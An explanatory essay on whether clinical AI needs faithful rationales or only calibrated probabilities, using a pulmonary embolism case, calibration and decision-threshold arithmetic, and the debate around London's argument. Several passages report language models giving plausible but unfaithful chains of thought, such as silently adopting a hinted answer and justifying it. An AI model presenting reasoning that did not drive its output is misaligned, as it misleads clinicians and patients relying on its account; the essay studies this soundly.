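# Which clinical decisions need a faithful AI rationale, and which need only a calibrated output

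## Faithful rationales, persuasive rationales and calibrated outputs

Clinical decision support is software that informs or recommends decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. Some systems are simple, such as an alert that fires when a doctor prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy. Others use machine learning to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Newer systems use language models, which write out a rationale along with their advice. A clinician may take the rationale for a report of how the software reached its advice, but the software may have reached it differently. How much this matters depends on what the clinician needs the rationale for. For some decisions, a reliable probability without a rationale may be enough.

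Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Her D-dimer, a blood marker that rises when the body breaks down clots, is high, but age, cancer and infection also raise it. A CT scan would show whether she has an embolism, but it would expose her to some radiation and require injected contrast dye, which can harm the kidneys. The software recommends the scan.

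It might also supply a probability with that recommendation, say 20%. In *Machine learning improves prediction of pulmonary thromboembolism*, Yoon, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a model that does this from blood tests, vital signs and medical history. They used the records of 2,525 emergency patients at a South Korean hospital. All had a raised D-dimer and a CT scan, and 573 had a clot.

It might instead supply a convincing paragraph that justifies a scan by citing her knee surgery three weeks ago, her fast pulse and her high D-dimer together. Most doctors would accept this because it is how a doctor would argue.

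Or it might give a true account of what moved the number, which for the Korean model would look rather different. Yoon and colleagues shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much worse the predictions became. D-dimer and a clotting-time test called aPTT ranked highest in all seven types of model they tried. Recent surgery or immobilisation was about as common among patients without clots (17.1%) as among those with them (18.3%). Earlier studies had linked a *short* aPTT to clots, but in this hospital the patients with clots had slightly longer times, perhaps because so many patients had cancer or took anticoagulants. If the model picked up that pattern, a doctor who read the true account might trust the recommendation less than one who read about the knee. Even this account would be incomplete for the woman's own case, since shuffling measures which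 variables matter across all patients, not what moved the number for one of them.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard names for the difference between persuasive and faithful rationales. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A faithful rationale correctly reports the factors that drove the output, while a persuasive rationale makes people accept the output, whether or not the rationale is faithful or even true.

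The word "persuasive" comes from Herman (2017), *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, which uses it in a narrower and more innocent sense. Herman's persuasive explanations give up some accuracy about the model to suit the reader, as when someone prunes a decision tree from forty levels to ten so that a person can understand it. Developers need not intend to mislead anyone, but if they test explanations on users, they will tend to keep the ones users like, and users like explanations that match what they already believe.

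Reading a rationale closely does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that a rationale is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model used. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is possible, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which inputs.

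Persuasive rationales worry people in medicine largely because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. A tired doctor with a full waiting room is tempted to accept a rationale that sounds right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) cites experiments in which people trusted advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

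For language models, the rationale is usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step text the model writes before or with its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that this text must meet to count as a faithful explanation. Suppose a model writes that the woman's D-dimer is high, that she had recent surgery, and that she therefore has about a 20% chance of a clot.

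*Causal relevance* requires each stated step to affect the model's output. If replacing "she had recent surgery" with "she had no recent surgery" leaves the output at 20%, the surgery step was not causally relevant.

*Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues use the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and add a wrong hint to the prompt, that the sides add up to 32. A model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. In the emergency department, the hint could be a line in the referral letter, "probably a clot", which the model adopts and then justifies with physiology.

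*Completeness* requires the text to include every factor that was critical to the answer, but not every internal computation. For example, the text must include the clotting time if it changed the estimate.

*Soundness* requires the reasoning to follow the proper standards, such as logic or, in a hospital, medical knowledge. The paper appears to contradict itself on whether soundness is necessary. It calls soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a paragraph later it calls all four conditions "jointly necessary". The first statement seems better, because an accurate account of a bad inference is still accurate, and a definition that required soundness would exclude some of the most useful explanations a clinician could get.

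Developers of medical AI often don't ask whether a model's rationale is faithful. Barez and colleagues reviewed 35 recent medical papers that used chain of thought and found that 14 based their methods or safety arguments on the text being a real record of the model's reasoning. But *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps stated by three commercial language models often did not drive their answers to medical questions.

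### Sound arguments and true reports

A clinician can also use a rationale as a checkable argument, meaning a case for a recommendation whose premises the clinician can verify from the patient, the record and medical knowledge, however the system reached the recommendation. Fok argues for explanations of this sort in general, using the example of a maze. If an AI outputs only the verdict that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust the verdict or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found it. On this view, explanations should be judged by whether they let someone verify the advice, and faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to making a decision.

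Some medical outputs can be checked the way a maze solution can. If software marks a clot on a particular CT image, a radiologist can look at that image. But Fok lists medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations do not permit verification, and the 20% estimate shows why. The doctor can confirm the surgery, the pulse and the D-dimer, but cannot check at the bedside that they add up to 20% rather than 8%.

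So whether an argument is medically sound and whether it faithfully reports the model are separate matters, and they come apart in both directions.

A rationale can be sound without being faithful to how the model reached its output. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained to find hip fractures on X-rays. On ordinary test images it scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers chose test images so that patients with and without fractures matched on variables such as age, pain, recent falls, the scanner and the urgency of the order, the score fell to 0.52. The network had mostly been picking up traces of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case. Another group's network kept its score of 0.99 in a similar test,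 though Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on. Suppose a language model wrote reports for the first network, and one correctly pointed to a break in the neck of the femur. The radiologist would see the break and be right to act on it, but the report would be a false account of how the network reached its output.

A rationale can also be faithful and report a bad reason. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that low-risk patients could stay out of hospital. The model adds up separate terms, one for each feature or pair of features, and anyone can look up what each term contributes. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This accurately describes what the model computes, but it is a bad reason to send an asthmatic home with pneumonia.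 Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, and the care was good enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) explain in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that the asthma term was right for the question the data could answer, which was how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. The researchers wanted to know who would survive without that care. People who say the model learned something false overlook this difference. Lasko and colleagues credit the readable model with exposing the problem, but they object to changing the asthma term by hand, which left the mismatch between the questions in place. The faithful rationale helped here because its readers knew enough medicine to find the asthma term absurd. They could have missed a less absurd term with the same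 fault.

The other two combinations are easier. The penicillin alert is sound and faithful because it displays the recorded allergy that triggered it, and that allergy is a good reason not to prescribe. A rationale would be neither if a language model copied "likely panic attack" from a triage note and then wrote that the woman's normal oxygen level ruled out a clot. The oxygen level did not produce the answer, and a normal level does not rule out a clot. A doctor who checked the medicine would catch this error without knowing anything about the model, but would find no medical error in the hip fracture report.

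### Calibration, ranking and accuracy

A model can report a probability without giving reasons, but the probability needs to be calibrated, which means it matches how often the event occurs. If a model estimates a 20% chance of a clot for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have one. If 40 do, the model underestimates risk, and doctors who rely on it will scan too few people.

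A single patient cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because a predicted risk of 20% is compatible with the woman having a clot or not having one. Assessing calibration takes many patients. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Yoon and colleagues report favourable calibration for their best model, but their test set included only 112 patients with clots, all from the hospital that supplied the training data. A model that is calibrated in one hospital may not be calibrated in another, where the disease may be rarer or the patients different.

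Calibration also depends on which patients are grouped together. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have cancer, and 15 of those 50 have clots, compared with 5 of the other 50. With 20 clots in 100 patients, the prediction is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but the true rate is 30% for patients with cancer and 10% for the rest. Calibration for every possible combination of patient features would remove this problem, but the 2019 paper calls that goal utopian.

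Calibration is different from the ability to rank patients by risk. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves its AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would then get a probability too low to prompt the surgery she needs. Conversely, a model that gave every patient in the Korean study the same probability, 22.7%, would be calibrated for that group but useless for deciding whom to scan.

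The 2019 paper compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked people very slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. As a result, with a cut-off of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify for intervention under NICE Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2.

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model sorts correctly into "disease" and "no disease", and it can be the most misleading of these measures. When Yoon and colleagues set their best model to catch 90% of clots, its accuracy on the 500 test patients was 51%. A rule that classified every patient as free of clots would have been right for 388 of the 500, or 78%, but would have missed every clot. No doctor would prefer that rule, because a missed clot does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Choosing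 the cut-off is a medical judgment about the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treatment is expected to do more good than harm.

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the woman's doctor should be given. Some hold that a well-validated, calibrated output is enough, and that a rationale adds little except the power to persuade. Others hold that clinicians need the model's actual reasons, because a number that is right on average doesn't show when the model is wrong about a particular patient. Still others think the answer varies by decision, depending on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can check the advice in time, and who is owed an explanation.

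## The view that a validated, calibrated output is enough

People who think doctors can act on a validated, calibrated output without a rationale often cite lithium. Doctors have prescribed it to stabilize patients' moods for more than half a century because experience and trials show that it works, although nobody is sure why. If medicine accepts a drug on this kind of evidence, the argument goes, it should accept software on the same basis.

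The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed the debate over whether clinicians must be able to understand why medical AI produces its outputs. They call London a figurehead for one side because other writers cite him so often.

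### London's argument

London begins by pointing out how little doctors and researchers know about causes. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will hold, but doctors rarely understand their treatments that well. They treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Researchers usually have a theory about why a new drug should help, yet roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

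London therefore concludes that a careful trial is a better guide than a theory. Trials have contradicted plausible rationales for treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of them got lung cancer, and more of them died, than in the comparison group.

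Doctors' judgments are often opaque too. A doctor who lowers a dose for a frail patient with kidney disease may be drawing on years of cases that she could not list, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently. If asked why, she will give a reason, but she may have constructed it after deciding. Requiring a faithful rationale from software would hold it to a standard that doctors often can't meet.

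This view depends mainly on a premise about accuracy. If the most accurate model is opaque and a hospital chooses a less accurate one that is easier to interpret, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they didn't need. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for these harms.

London adds that readable models can mislead, because someone who can read the model may be tempted to treat an association as a cause. Suppose a hospital learns that its model uses a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient will be readmitted. The hospital still doesn't know how to prevent the readmission, because the test result may have no causal connection with what brings patients back.

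London asks for more than accuracy, and wants regulators to treat models somewhat like drugs, with a stated use, tests on several data sets, trials against usual care and regular audits afterwards. The philosopher Thomas Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this kind of reasoning a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. London limits the argument to areas where causal knowledge is poor, so it gives no reason to hide the recorded allergy that triggered a penicillin alert.

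The accuracy premise is open to challenge. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several empirical studies that failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Blackman and Veerapen counter mathematically that explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall. This is true, but the two can tie, and hospitals choose among the few existing models. When an explainable model does as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one.

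The lithium comparison is also weaker than it looks. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she does know why she chose it for this patient. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote would hesitate to prescribe it to a patient whose age group or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can also compare a patient with those in a model's training data. She can if the developer publishes the details, but she will only compare the factors she thinks of, and few doctors would have thought to ask about the scanner in the hip fracture study.

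Another difference is that a lithium trial measures what happens to people who take lithium, while Yoon and colleagues measured whether their model's predictions of clots came true. They did not test whether patients do better when doctors see the predictions. London asks for trials that do test this, so the difference is no objection to the principle, but a model that has only passed an accuracy test does not yet have the kind of evidence that lithium has.

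### Why an explanation may add little

Someone could accept London's case and still want an explanation as an extra check. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to provide one that works for individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation instead. For example, a heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. If it colours the lower left lung, a doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably feel reassured, but she can't tell from the map whether the model responded to the cloudy patch there, the edge of the heart or a wire lying across the chest.

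Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a more general problem. Developers often explain an opaque algorithm by building a second algorithm that describes the first, so doctors need a reason to trust both. The second algorithm may ignore variables that mattered, and the people reading its output usually can't inspect it either.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative, computational reliabilism, is the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and real data, and test whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts to judge the system. Durán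 and Jongsma say this approach does not require transparency, which seems to conflict with their later claim that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, and that people have mistakenly tied it to who or what makes the decision. If Robbins's daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants to know why, but if she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" will do. One medical example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Another is software that classifies moles. The only consequence of calling a mole malignant is a biopsy, and dermatologists themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks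 like.

These examples are less harmless than Robbins suggests, because the risk depends on what people do when the software finds nothing. If the software calls a melanoma benign, the patient may go home untreated. An operator who would have recognised a cardiac arrest may also become less alert when the software raises no alarm, a worry Robbins mentions in a footnote.

Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that this person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. But knowing which considerations are acceptable isn't enough to write that program. The doctor of the woman with chest pain knows that recent surgery, a fast pulse and a high D-dimer are all acceptable. She doesn't know how much each should count, but a model can learn that from thousands of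 patients.

Robbins is stricter than London in one respect. If a decision needs an explanation, Robbins would rule out using machine learning for it, however accurate the model.

### How a probability can settle a decision

The argument that a number is enough to act on comes from decision theory, and the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set it out for medicine in 1975. It is needed because doubts about explanations do not show that a number is enough.

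Suppose the CT scanner is out of order for the night, and the woman's doctor must decide whether to start an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. Let *p* be the probability that she has a clot. Let *benefit* be how much better off the drug makes a patient with a clot, and *harm* be how much worse off it makes a patient without one.

Treating her has an expected gain of *p* × benefit and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × harm. The doctor should treat if the gain is larger. The treatment threshold is the probability at which the two are equal:

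*p* × benefit = (1 − *p*) × harm

Adding *p* × harm to both sides gives *p* × (harm + benefit) = harm, and therefore:

*p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is four times the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. If the harm is 1 unit, the benefit is 4, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

We can check this with 100 patients. If each has a 30% chance of a clot, treating them all does 30 × 4 = 120 units of good and 70 units of harm, so the doctor should treat. If each has a 10% chance, treatment does 40 units of good and 90 of harm, so the doctor should not treat. At 20%, which is the woman's chance, the good and harm are equal, at 80 units each.

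Nothing in the formula asks why *p* is 20% rather than 8%. If *p* is right, and the doctor and patient have settled how bad the bleeding and the clot would be, a rationale cannot change which choice is better. It can matter to this choice only by showing that one of the three quantities is wrong. This seems to be the best argument for the view, and it doesn't depend on lithium or on how well doctors explain themselves. (Whether clinicians actually use probabilities in this way is a separate, empirical question.)

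A model can supply *p*, but doctors still have to judge the harm and benefit of treatment. Durán and Jongsma describe software that finds a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If the first group thinks the benefit is four times the harm and the second thinks they are equal, their thresholds for treatment are 20% and 50%. A baby with a 30% risk would then get antibiotics only from the first group. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliable knowledge is necessary for acting but not sufficient. An explanation from the model would not settle this disagreement, because both groups already accept its prediction.

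### Whether the probability is right

The argument holds only if *p* is accurate enough for the patient in front of the doctor. Developers must have tested the model on similar patients and must know what happened to them. Conditions must not have changed much since then. The probabilities must be calibrated both overall and within important subgroups.

Equipment and working conditions, like patients, need to be similar to those in the validation. Google built software to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, from photographs. Theunissen and Browning (2022) recount in *Putting explainable AI in context* that the developers trained it on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%, roughly as good as a person. In clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the software did much worse on them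 or could not read them. Poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand meant that it could not grade many of the photographs taken there. Nurses found the software a burden. A difference between the patients or equipment a model was validated on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. A rationale would not have helped much, since there is no output to explain when the software can't read the photograph.

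London's critics use this case to argue that results from drug trials transfer better than results from trials of models. Doctors commonly expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. This difference makes sense because lithium acts on bodies, which are much alike from one hospital to the next, while a model relies on images and records, which depend on the lighting, the scanner and which tests local doctors prefer to order.

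Shortcut learning is harder to notice. A model learns a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to accompany the disease in its training data instead of on the disease itself. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) studied models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers of such models had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from, for example by the lettering that hospital staff add to mark left and right. The models did well on images from familiar sources but much worse on images from new hospitals.

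Blackman and Veerapen, who side with London, argue that faults like those in both cases lie in the algorithm and its training data, and that openness about how developers built and tested a model will expose them. Explaining each output may not expose them, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible explanation. On this view, the remedy is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from places that did not supply its training data.

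The evidence mostly supports this view. The problems with the retinopathy software became obvious once nurses used it. Badgeley and colleagues exposed the hip fracture network's weakness by choosing better test images, without needing the network's reasons. But DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods to find the lettering, and they warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. That is a good reason for developers to look inside a model before they release it, but a weaker reason to show a rationale to every doctor, because a doctor sees one X-ray at a time and will find it harder to spot the pattern.

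The reply also adds work for hospitals. If a model that works at one hospital can fail at another in the same city, each hospital has to test it on its own patients before relying on its probabilities, whereas it can prescribe lithium without repeating the drug's trials.

Developers also need to know patients' outcomes, and often they know them for only some patients. Yoon and colleagues knew which of their patients had clots because every patient in the study had a CT scan, but doctors had ordered those scans only for people they thought should have one. The study therefore cannot show whether the model is calibrated for people whom doctors sent home unscanned, and a model meant to help decide whom to scan would also be used on those people.

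Treatment hides what would have happened without it. If doctors give antibiotics to every baby the software flags, nobody learns which babies would have stayed well untreated. London makes the related point that a hospital could use the pneumonia model to look for patients who need more than usual care, but that nobody had validated it for deciding who could safely have less.

Conditions can also change after a model has passed its tests. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a medical-records software company, to predict which patients would rapidly get worse. Nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at the time because the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus had mutated and was infecting a wider range of people, and doctors knew more about treating it, but the model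 hadn't changed. Theunissen and Browning argue that by then hospitals were no longer justified in relying on it without an independent test.

When a predicted risk is at the treatment threshold, poor calibration within subgroups can hide which patients would benefit from treatment. In the earlier example, 100 patients had a predicted risk of 20%, but the true risk was 30% for the half with cancer and 10% for the rest. With the harms and benefits above, treating all 100 has no net benefit. Treating only the 50 with cancer does 60 units of good and 35 of harm, a net gain of 25, but the doctor could not identify this option from a predicted risk that was the same for everyone.

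A device can work less well for some patients even when we understand how it works. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, a well-known principle. Its developers had tested it in a mostly white community. In 2020 researchers compared its readings with blood samples and found that it often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin, who therefore seemed less ill than they were. Robbins makes the same point about mole classifiers that do badly on dark skin. The software is worse at the task for those patients, but it doesn't use skin colour as a reason for its answer, so a list of its reasons might not reveal the problem.

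But testing subgroups takes many patients, because the suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve applies to each subgroup separately. The Korean test set had too few clots to meet that minimum even with all patients combined. For many models, nobody yet knows whether this condition holds.

Buijsman objects that even an accurate *p* may not lead to good decisions, because a person has to decide how to use it. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from software that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, mainly because they usually kept their first answer when the software disagreed. The same reasoning applies to medicine, though the task is very different. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still leads to better final results, outcomes give no reason to reject it. Researchers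 should therefore test the doctor and the software together, rather than the software alone.

### Explaining the institution instead of the output

A doctor at a bedside can't check these conditions herself, so Theunissen and Browning propose that the institutions behind a system should explain it to her. An institutional explanation covers what the system is for, how its developers tested it and on whom, which clinicians helped design it, where it is unreliable, and who will audit it and when.

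The woman's doctor might learn from an institutional explanation that the Korean model estimates the chance of a clot in emergency patients who have a raised D-dimer and whom doctors have already chosen to scan. The doctor might also learn that the developers tested the model on 500 patients at one hospital, and that nobody has tested it at the doctor's own hospital. These facts would help the doctor judge how far to trust the 20% more than a paragraph about knee surgery would.

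Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to the asthma case. They argue that the doctors needed to know that the model predicted deaths under usual care, and that they could not have learned this from a list of its most predictive features, because asthma would rightly have appeared near the top. The list is more useful than this suggests, because seeing asthma there would make a doctor suspicious. She could not learn from the list what had gone wrong, but someone who understood the training data could tell her.

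They also describe one author's friend, who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Software predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return, and the staff pressed her to have it. They could not tell her how the developers had trained the software, which cancers it was most reliable for, when it had last been evaluated or what factors it had used. Only the last of these concerns the rationale for the prediction.

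One weakness of the proposal is that the company selling a system will often write the explanation of how it was tested. A reassuring account of careful testing can be as persuasive and as unfaithful as one of a diagnosis, so the explanation needs to include results that outsiders can check.

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one. They searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications from 25 journals, spanning six years. Some writers think the answer depends on the type of decision. In *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), for example, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues accept that accuracy comes first when only outcomes matter, but want explanations when hospitals allocate scarce livers.

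Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments do not yet show that explainability is necessary when a clinician makes the decision. They think the arguments do count against opaque systems that decide alone, and they complain that critics often conflate the two cases. They compare an opaque output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them sensibly, as one consideration among several. But guideline committees usually publish their reasoning, so a doctor who disagrees can see which step she rejects. If a model gives her only a probability, such as 20%, and she disagrees, she can't tell whether she or the model has missed something.

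## The view that clinicians need the model's actual reasons

People who hold this view think a doctor who disagrees with a model should be able to find out why its estimate differs from hers. A faithful rationale would show her what led to the model's estimate, and she could then judge whether to change her own.

### The principle of explicability

The best-known statement of the view covers AI in general. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of ethical principles for AI with the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. They concluded that AI needs a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). In their view the other four depend on it, because judging whether a system helps people, harms them or treats them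 fairly requires some understanding of it.

Critics object that this makes explicability a means to the other four principles rather than a principle of its own. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, replies that a principle can be justified by connecting general moral aims to medical practice. Either way, the principle does not specify who needs to understand the system, or how well. Both a published validation study and a faithful account of one prediction give a doctor some understanding of a model.

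*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations of how a system reaches conclusions in general from explanations of an individual prediction. Doctors have only the general kind for a blood test, since they know the chemistry but can't explain why one patient's result came out as it did. Amann and colleagues think that riskier uses of AI will regularly require the individual kind, and that good performance is enough by itself only where explanation is impossible. On this view, a hospital has a duty to explain individual predictions where it can, but displaying unfaithful explanations does not fulfil that duty.

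Defenders of this view tend to conflate three arguments: that clinicians must be able to justify their decisions, adapt general advice to the individual patient, and take responsibility for the result. These arguments support different conclusions, and only one makes a strong case for a faithful rationale at the bedside.

### Justifying a decision

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) starts from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy. Chan's "Core Claim" is that such care requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. A patient may refuse to believe a bad diagnosis until the doctor can show how she reached it. A patient is also more likely to keep taking a drug with unpleasant side effects if the doctor can explain why that drug is worth taking.

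This is a good argument for explanations that can be checked, but they need not be the model's actual reasons. If the woman with chest pain asks why she needs a scan, her doctor can tell her about her surgery, her pulse, her D-dimer result and what an untreated clot can do. All of that can be true and relevant even if the software reached its recommendation some other way. Chan largely accepts this, and allows doctors to use an opaque system as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, provided they can confirm its suggestions independently.

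Cases are harder when the doctor can't confirm the AI's suggestion. Chan would rule out opaque AI there, except for patients whose situation is so desperate that they have little to lose. But Chan also recognises that much of AI's appeal lies in these cases, because software can find patterns in the data that no doctor knows about. The rule would therefore forbid many of the uses that could benefit patients most.

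In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues think a model's accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient. A plausible rationale can be wrong, as it was for radical mastectomy. Doctors used to give dopamine to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because it increases urine output, but trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

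A faithful rationale can also fail to justify a decision to the person it affects. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine a woman with advanced cancer who hopes to live six more months, until her granddaughter is born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted years of life recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. Learning how heavily the algorithm weighted each blood test would not tell her whether the advice suits her. Knowing whether chemotherapy is likely to keep her alive for six months, and how much she would suffer, would help her. A well-validated model could predict both without giving its reasons.

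### Fitting the advice to one patient

A model's estimate describes patients who share the features it used. An individual patient has other features too, and a good doctor takes them into account. To do this correctly, she has to know which features the model has already used.

Suppose a man comes to the same emergency department that night, and the model gives him a 10% chance of a clot in the lung. His doctor finds that one calf is swollen and tender, which matters because clots in the lung often start in the leg. If this finding is four times as common among patients with a clot as among patients without one, it multiplies the odds of a clot by four.

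A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by four gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%.

We can check this with 1,000 patients to whom the model gives a 10% chance of a clot. Of these, 100 have a clot and 900 do not. If 40 of the 100 with a clot and 90 of the 900 without one have a swollen calf, 130 patients have the finding. Of those 130, 40 have a clot, or 31%.

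That calculation is right if the model did not use the calf swelling. If the model used it correctly, 10% is already the risk for patients like this man who have a swollen calf. Multiplying by four would count the swelling twice, so the probability should stay at 10%.

With a treatment threshold of 20%, the doctor should start an anticoagulant at 31% but not at 10%. Either mistake leaves patients worse off overall. Suppose again that the drug does 4 units of good to a patient with a clot and 1 unit of harm to a patient without one, and that 130 patients have a swollen calf. If the model left out the swelling, 40 of them have clots, and treating them all does 160 units of good and 90 of harm. A doctor who stays at 10% and withholds the drug gives up a net gain of 70. If the model had already counted the swelling, only 13 have clots. A doctor who multiplies anyway and treats everyone does 52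 units of good and 117 of harm, a net loss of 65.

The best argument for this view seems to be that a doctor can know the calibrated probability and the treatment threshold, examine her patient carefully, and still be unable to tell whether to treat him.

Some evidence suggests that doctors make this kind of mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions and found that the radiologists did no better on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that someone who treats overlapping information as independent can decide worse with an AI's help than without it, although extra information never makes a perfectly rational person's decisions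 worse on average.

### When a list of inputs is enough

The doctor can often find out without a rationale whether a model used the man's calf swelling. The Korean model, for example, uses a fixed list of inputs. If calf swelling isn't on a model's list, the model did not use it. A model also can't have used the swelling if it ran before anyone had examined the man's legs.

Even then, 31% may be too high. A clot in the leg can raise the D-dimer as well as make the calf swell, so a model that used the D-dimer has already counted part of the evidence from the calf. The doctor needs to know how many times more common a swollen calf is in patients with clots than in patients without, among those to whom the model gives the same estimate. To get from 10% to the 20% threshold, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the overlap reduces the factor from 4 to 3, she should still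 treat him, and if it reduces it to 2, she should not. A faithful rationale would not give her this factor, which someone has to measure in patients.

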